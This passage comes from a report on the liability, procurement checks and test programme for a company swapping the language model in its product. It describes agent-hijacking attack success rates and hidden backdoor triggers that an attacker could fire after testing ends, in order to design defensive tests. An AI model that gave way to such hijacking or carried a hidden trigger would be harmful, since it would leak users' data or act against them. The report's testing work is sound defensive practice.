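The right to compensation usually lasts ten years from when the product reached the market, and up to 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. Open weights help because the company can store the exact files and rerun the prescription in 2035, while a closed provider may have retired the old model by then. The company should store the prompts, settings and test results with the files, and keep patients' data only as long as data protection law allows.

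One objection is that the app's answer is only information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the old law that a wrong health tip didn't make a newspaper a defective product. The tip had led a reader to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. An app that wrongly sends a reminder every morning seems more like a malfunctioning product than a newspaper article. A chatbot that only states the wrong dose is closer to the newspaper, and the courts haven't yet decided how the new directive applies to it.

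### How American law differs

In an American negligence case, the same patient would have to prove that the company injured her by failing to take reasonable care. If the company had compared both models on weekly prescriptions and fixed the errors it found, it would have a real defence, even if it missed one. Without such an easy test, it would struggle to defend itself, much as Buick did over the wheel it had not inspected. No court seems to have decided how much testing reasonable care requires when a company swaps the model in its product.

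Most US states also allow product liability claims without proof of fault, but courts disagree on whether software is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let such claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. The ruling came early in the case, which did not involve switching models.

Deception law applies even if nobody has been hurt. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a statement or omission that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. In 2025 it accused the software company Workado of advertising an AI detector as 98% accurate when independent testing on general content put it at 53%. A company takes a similar risk if it switches models but still advertises the old model's accuracy, or if its website still names Claude when the product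 runs on DeepSeek.

Saying nothing about a swap is harder to judge. Silence can be deceptive if it makes the company's other statements misleading, such as a promise about who processes customers' data. No American court seems to have decided whether a company that has never said anything about its old model must tell consumers about a new one.

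## Vendor questionnaires and a test programme that fits the time available

Business customers often ask an application company whether it has replaced its model. Many send a questionnaire before they buy, and the company sends similar questions to its own suppliers. If it downloads a model's weights, though, it may have no supplier to ask. A questionnaire also can't show how a new model will behave inside a particular product, so the company has to test that itself, usually in the few weeks between the model's release and the day it wants to switch.

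### What companies use now

Standard security questionnaires now have sections on AI. Examples include the universities' form described in EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit* and the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026), which the industry group released in June. The AI-CAIQ has 320 questions, according to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance into Assessment Framework* (2026). One sample question is "Are audit policies reviewed annually?" A company could truthfully answer yes and still switch models without testing the new one.

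The questionnaire draws partly on two general frameworks. The AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 by the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. It groups risk management work under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) but sets no score that a model must reach. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, covers how an organisation manages AI, including its policies, responsibilities and risk assessments. An auditor can certify a company's management system against it, but this certification doesn't assess the quality of a particular model.

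Banks have faced stricter expectations. In 2011, US regulators issued guidance that banks should validate their models, including those they bought. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026. The OCC's bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents from the new guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticise a bank for not following it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that banks' general duties to manage risk still cover these tools. A company selling to a bank should still expect questions, but the bank has less official guidance on what to ask about a language model than about a credit-scoring formula.

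An *AI bill of materials* is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. It can include the model and its version, the models it came from, the datasets, the licences and the checksums. For most open-weight models the dataset entries will stay nearly empty because the developer hasn't published the information, but the other entries are still useful. For example, when the US government ordered agencies to remove DeepSeek, a supplier with an up-to-date list could have found every affected product in minutes.

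### One questionnaire, question by question

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* is a short form that American public agencies send to AI vendors. The table lists some of its questions, slightly shortened, and who could answer them for a product that runs on downloaded weights.

| Question | Who can answer it |
|---|---|
| What does the system do, and what kind of model does it use? | The application company |
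| What data was used to train it? | Only the developer, except for the company's own fine-tuning data |
| Was all training data legally obtained and fully licensed? | Nobody outside the developer, and possibly not the developer either |
| How well does it perform, and on what test data? | The company, if it has tested its product |
| What biases does it exhibit? | The company, but only for the biases it has tested |
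| What conditions does it perform poorly under? | The company, in part |
| How does it explain its predictions? | The company can show sources, but not how the weights produced the answer |
| Can users stay on the current model after an update? | The company, which can say yes if it keeps the old weights |
| Which data protection rules does it follow? | The company and its host |

A developer that collected billions of web pages may not know who owns all of them, and courts are still deciding when it needs a licence. An honest answer to the third question is therefore "we don't know", along with whatever the developer has published.

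The American Civil Liberties Union's *Generative AI Vendor Questionnaire* (2025) asks for much more, including the share of each language in the training data, the working conditions of the people who labelled it, and whether the creators of the works were notified and paid. An application company can't answer any of this for DeepSeek or Kimi. The form does let vendors explain why information is missing, which is sensible because a form that accepts only yes or no encourages guessing.

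Vendors often leave out even information they could obtain. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 completed FactSheets. Of these, 22 gave little or no relevant information about training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. One reason is that the coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising. Agencies that read the forms often rely on security certificates instead, because no comparable certificate covers how a model behaves.

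Neither form includes a question about which host runs the model, whether the host has compressed it, or what the vendor tested when it last switched models. The vendor can answer all three, and a customer would learn more from those answers than from another paragraph about "diverse" training data.

### How many firms test, and how long reviews take

The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* reports that 64% of organisations had a process for assessing an AI tool's security before deploying it, up from 37% a year earlier. But 24% assessed each tool only once, and a single assessment is out of date once the tool's model is swapped.

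Surveys about testing give lower numbers than those about security. ITPro's *Red teaming comes to the fore as devs tackle AI application flaws* reports that only a third of organisations test their AI applications adequately, according to Applause, which sells software testing. THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026) reports that only 6% of student-facing AI systems undergo any testing. None of these figures is specifically about switching models. Ncontracts also found that 72% of the 173 financial professionals it surveyed were only partly aware of which vendors use AI.

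Formal supplier reviews are slow. In ProcessUnity's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,465 practitioners, 60% said one assessment takes at least four months, and 63% said it takes more than 40 hours of staff time. Much of the delay comes from waiting for suppliers, and the Ponemon Institute's *State of Third-Party Risk Assessments*, which summarises the same survey, reports that 27% never return the questionnaire. ProcessUnity sells software for speeding up these reviews, so it benefits if people think they are slow. KPMG (2026) found that most technology, media and telecoms firms take on a new supplier within 60 days, but this is a narrower group of firms, and the 60 days may not include fixing the problems a review finds.

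Lindy moved from Claude to DeepSeek V4 within 46 days of the preview. A five-month review begun on the day of the preview would still have been under way when DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. Reviews by Lindy's customers can also go out of date. In the Ponemon survey, 45% of respondents said they hear about changes in a supplier's risks once a year or never, so a customer could approve an assistant that runs on Claude and not learn about the switch to DeepSeek until the next annual questionnaire.

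### Hours: documents and files

The quickest checks come first because any of them can end the project. An engineer records the exact version of the model, compares the checksums with the developer's and accepts only file formats that can't run code. A lawyer reads the licence. Cooley also recommends finding out who owns the developer and whether export controls or other trade restrictions apply to it.

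Someone then checks the customer list for contracts or laws that exclude the model, its developer or its host. A federal agency on the list may have to stay on the old model, and it's better to learn that before spending two weeks on prompts. The company also asks the host which files it runs, at what precision, how long a document it accepts and where it stores data. All this should take one or two people a day or two, and the results go into the bill of materials.

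### Days: the same requests through both models

Next, the company sends the same requests to the old and new models through the finished product. Most of these requests should come from real use, with customers' permission. The rest are the specialised tests described earlier, on refusals, hijacking, political subjects and irrelevant details. A workable set for one model might look like this.

| Test | Design | Answers |
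|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 1,200 requests, once each | 1,200 |
| Refusals, right and wrong | 200 requests, five times each | 1,000 |
| Agent hijacking | 40 scenarios, 25 times each | 1,000 |
| Political subjects | 50 matched pairs, ten times each | 1,000 |
| Irrelevant details | 40 tasks in two versions, ten times each | 800 |

The hijacking scenarios need the most repetition because an attacker can keep trying. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, five kinds of attack on a Claude model succeeded 57% of the time on average with one attempt and 80% with 25 attempts. The company should also look at the results for each scenario separately, because an average can obscure an attack that rarely works but steals every file when it does.

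Suppose the new model handles 300 requests without a failure. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of n clean answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the highest rate that would produce them at least 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and the bound looks much less comfortable for a busy product.

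| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a week this allows, at two million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |
| 6,000,000 | 0.00005% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

The formula assumes independent trials. Asking 30 questions ten times each produces 300 answers, but a model that answers a question well once will probably answer it well again. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 55 independent ones, and the bound is about 5.5%, not 1%. For ordinary work, it is therefore better to add different questions than to repeat the same ones.

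Comparing two models takes more data than most people expect. Say the old model wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate requests and the company wants to notice if the new one refuses 4%. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the rise (80% *power*), the number of requests per model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140.

That is why the table above has 1,200 ordinary requests. Detecting a rise in wrongful refusals from 2% to 3% takes about 3,820 requests per model, while detecting a rise from 2% to 10% takes about 135. Sending both models the same requests can reduce the number needed. If 3% of the requests are wrongly refused only by the new model and 1% only by the old one, about 780 requests are enough to detect the difference.

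None of this limits the risk from a hidden trigger, because the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample. If a trigger phrase appears in one request in ten million, a sample of 3,000 has only a 0.03% chance of including it. An attacker also chooses when to use the phrase. Someone could send 50,000 emails containing it the day after testing ends, and the failure rate measured in the test would not predict how the model handles them.

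### When a language model marks the answers

A small team can't read 5,000 answers from each of two models, so companies usually have another model mark them. Ordinary software should do whatever marking it can, such as checking the format or comparing a dose with the correct one. Judging whether a refusal was reasonable takes a language model, and language models make mistakes. The one CrowdStrike used was fairly good, with 91% accuracy at spotting vulnerable code.

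Small errors by the marker matter a lot when failures are rare. Take a marker that misses 10% of wrongful refusals and wrongly flags 5% of good answers (invented but realistic rates). If the old model's true rate is 2%, the marker reports

0.9 × 2% + 0.05 × 98% = 6.7%.

For a new model with a true rate of 4%, the measured rate is 8.4%. Most of the flags are false alarms, and the measured difference between the models shrinks from 2 points to 1.7. Detecting that difference would take almost 3,800 requests per model instead of 1,140.

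A person can remove the false alarms by reading every flagged answer. Missed failures are harder to find because nobody reads the answers the marker has passed. If someone reads 400 passed answers and finds no problem, the failure rate among all passed answers could still be as high as 0.75% by the rule of three. The company can also plant 100 known bad answers and count how many the marker catches. If the marker catches only half, a clean result from 3,000 answers supports an upper bound of 0.2% on the failure rate, rather than 0.1%.

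### The same weights on different hosts

All these tests should run on the service that customers will use. Moonshot AI learned how much this matters from complaints about its Kimi K2 model. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends each host 4,000 requests that may require a tool, such as a search, and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own service. This table shows how many of the tool calls had the required format in November 2025.

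| Host | Kimi K2, September version | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own service | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| DeepInfra | 100% | 86.9% |
| NovitaAI | 100% | 96.5% |
| Atlas Cloud | 72.4% | 95.7% |
| Together | 72.0% | 84.6% |

At 72%, more than one tool call in four is malformed, which would severely impair most agents. Cursor used Fireworks for Composer 2, and Lindy chose Atlas Cloud for DeepSeek. Lindy's results may have been fine, since it used a different model months later. DeepInfra was perfect on one version of Kimi and well below perfect on the other, so a company can't assume that a host that works well with one model will work well with every model.

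The most likely cause is ordinary software problems. Four hosts scored within a point of one another on the September version, close to the 73% and 76% that Moonshot measured for two free programs that many hosts use to run models. One of those programs is vLLM, whose *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises using Kimi releases with updated chat templates. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many odd benchmark scores to hosts using the wrong randomness settings.

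A host can also make too few tool calls, even when all of them are valid. For the September version, Groq made only 1,042 calls, all valid, against 1,274 on Moonshot's service. An assistant that doesn't look up an order when it should may invent the answer instead. Some disagreement is normal, though. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly, K2 Thinking's agreement with the reference answers on when to call a tool averaged only 76%, so Moonshot accepts hosts that score above 73%. A company should likewise test its reference model twice before deciding that a host is different.

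Moonshot sells access to Kimi, so it gains when other hosts look bad. But anyone can repeat much of the test, because Moonshot has published the code and half of the test requests. Several rival hosts also got perfect scores for format.

Compression also causes differences. *Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 services running OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy on a hard mathematics test ranged from 41.5% to 51%, and the cost of each correct answer from $0.006 to $0.030. The six services that stored the weights at 8-bit precision averaged 9 points below the 13 that used 16 bits. A quick general-knowledge test showed no gap, so a company needs difficult tasks of its own to notice the loss. Many of these services labelled the compressed version, but *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing models, warns that some hosts may not.

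Compression brought back some of the censorship that Perplexity had removed from DeepSeek-R1, so the company also has to test the host's version of the model with the political questions. After switching models, the company should send the host about 200 of the hardest requests every week, because the host can change its software at any time.

### Weeks: real traffic, and a way back

In a *shadow test*, the company copies real requests to the new model without showing users its answers. This finds problems that the test set missed, such as one big customer's strangely formatted emails. The software must either block the new model's actions or return recorded results. Otherwise, the shadow assistant will send every email a second time. The new host also receives real customer data, so the contracts have to allow that before the test begins.

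A company that handles two million conversations a week can run a shadow test by copying 1% of them to the new model, which gives 20,000 conversations a week to compare. It can count refusals, malformed answers and tool calls automatically, then have someone read a few hundred cases where the models disagree. A shadow test can't show how a conversation with the new model would have continued, because each user is replying to the old one.

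The next step is to release the new model to a small share of users and increase the share if nothing goes wrong. If a product has two million conversations a week, a failure rate of 0.1% would affect about 20 customers a week at a 1% share, compared with 2,000 at full release. Smaller products need a larger share. With 5,000 conversations a week, a 1% share is only 50, and it would take about 23 weeks to collect the 1,140 needed to detect the rise in refusals. A 25% share would take less than a week. The customers whom a failure would harm most should get the new model last.

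Before any user gets the new model, the company should rehearse switching back to the old one with real traffic and time how long it takes. To switch back, it needs the old prompts, an active account with the old provider and enough capacity there. It should also check that the provider isn't about to retire the old model.

A test programme can easily overlook conversations that are already under way when the company switches models. Moonshot explains that Kimi K2 may produce broken tool calls if earlier calls in the conversation aren't labelled in a particular format. A conversation that began on Claude could therefore fail when it moves to Kimi, and might also fail if it moves back.

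Switching back automatically also depends on the host reporting its faults correctly. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* describes services that send the wrong error code or an empty error message, so the software may not detect the failure. The rehearsal should therefore include a deliberate fault. Switching back also doesn't recall an email that the new model has already sent.

### What should stop a swap, and who decides

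The company should write down its limits before it sees the results. Otherwise, a team that has spent three weeks on a new model and expects large savings will find a reason to dismiss each bad result. These are reasonable defaults.

| Finding | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| The licence, a law or a contract forbids the use | Stop, or keep the affected customers on the old model | Legal lead |
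| The files don't match the developer's checksums | Stop and delete them | Security lead |
| A hijacked assistant can send out data despite the software's limits | Stop until the limits block it | Security lead |
| The model carries out dangerous requests that the old one refused | Stop until a filter catches them | Security lead |
| The host's results differ from the developer's by more than normal variation | Get the host to fix it, or change host | Engineering lead |
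| Answers on political subjects leave out more facts | Stop for news and education, restrict the subject elsewhere | Product lead |
| Wrongful refusals rise from 2% to 4% | Fix the prompts, or accept it and tell support staff | Product lead |

In a company of 25 people, one person may hold two or three of these jobs. The person responsible for the model bill still shouldn't make the decision alone. Someone who deals with customers, such as the head of support, is a good choice for a second signature.

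A medical product needs different limits from a writing aid, mainly because the two differ in who notices a mistake and whether anyone can undo it. A person who asks for a politer email reads the draft before sending it, and loses a minute if it's bad. For a writing aid, a day reviewing documents and a few hundred comparisons are probably enough, with a release to a small share of users instead of a long shadow test.

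A patient may follow a wrong dose for days. An app that reads 20,000 prescriptions a week with an error rate of 0.1% gets 20 wrong, and 3,000 tests without an error wouldn't rule out that rate. More testing alone can't solve this, so the app needs a check outside the model, such as software that compares each dose with a medicines database, or a pharmacist who confirms unusual ones.

The medical company also has to choose its test cases deliberately. In the earlier example, the new model misread 3% of weekly prescriptions as daily. A test with 200 weekly prescriptions would almost certainly reveal that. But if only 1% of all prescriptions are weekly, 200 chosen at random would include about two, and the test would have about a 6% chance of catching the fault. A pharmacist should list the dangerous cases to test, and one serious error on any of them should stop the swap.

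### Cost, elapsed time and the swaps companies actually made

The model calls cost much less than staff time. With 10,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per request, 5,000 requests cost about $8 at V4 Flash's list price, and $375 on a closed model at an assumed $5 per million tokens in and $25 out. Having that closed model mark all 10,000 answers might add $600. The estimates below assume staff time costs $100 an hour and the company doesn't yet have a test set.

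| Stage | Staff hours | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and files | 12 | 1 day |
| Comparing the two models, including 40 hours reading answers | 80 | 7 days |
| Shadow test | 30 | 7 days |
| Release to a small share of users, with a rehearsed return | 20 | 21 days |
| Total | 142 | 36 days |

That comes to about $15,000, including the model calls. If Lindy saves $3 million a year, it would earn back that amount in less than two days. The 36 days also fit inside the 46 that Lindy had, and overlap with the live testing it did anyway. Kimi K2.5 was 51 days old when Cursor launched Composer 2, so finishing the tests before starting training would have left 15 days for training. Cursor could have tested the base model while training its own version, but the final version would have needed another comparison.

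The full programme won't always fit the time available. When DeepSeek replaced V4 Pro with V4.1 Flash on its own service, customers had about four days, enough to check the documents and run a short comparison but not a proper shadow test. A better plan was to move V4 Pro to another host and test the replacement at a normal pace. Staying on an older version is also more common than you would expect from the news. In the traffic analysed in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, older versions of DeepSeek and Qwen stayed in use after newer ones came out.

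### Can a small firm afford this?

For some firms the full programme isn't worth the money. If a startup spends $500 a month on its model and a swap would save 90%, it would take almost three years to recover the programme's $15,000 cost. ProcessUnity's survey is little help to firms this small, because it counts any organisation with up to 10,000 employees as small.

Such a firm can do a reduced version in about 20 hours. It checks the licence, the files and its customer contracts, sends 300 requests to both models, reads the answers, and makes sure it can switch back. At $100 an hour this costs $2,000, which is still more than four months of savings. If that is too much, the swap probably isn't worth making, because fixing one bad week could easily take longer than 20 hours. A firm whose product handles health records or can send money shouldn't use the reduced version, even if the firm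 is small.

Firms can also use each other's work. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* tool replays Moonshot's published requests against any host running Kimi K2, and CAISI has released its improvements to a set of hijacking tests. Firms that run the same weights could share one careful backdoor scan or one set of political questions. The GovAI Coalition, which had more than 850 member agencies in August 2025, shows that organisations will share a registry when somebody maintains it.

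The coalition's registry also has weaknesses, since its vendors describe their own products and many leave out the numbers. Shared results would be more useful if someone other than the seller ran the tests and published the date, host, settings and failures. Part of each test set should stay private, as Moonshot's does, so that hosts can't tune their service to it. Lindy's founder was right that no single firm has much reason to pay for the tests. Industry groups, insurers and large customers are better placed to do so, because each would otherwise pay for the same test many times.

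Shared tests can't cover a firm's own prompts, tools and customers. A public result might show that Kimi calls tools correctly on a particular host, but not that it files a dentist's invoices under the right patient. The firm has to test the filing with its own 300 requests.
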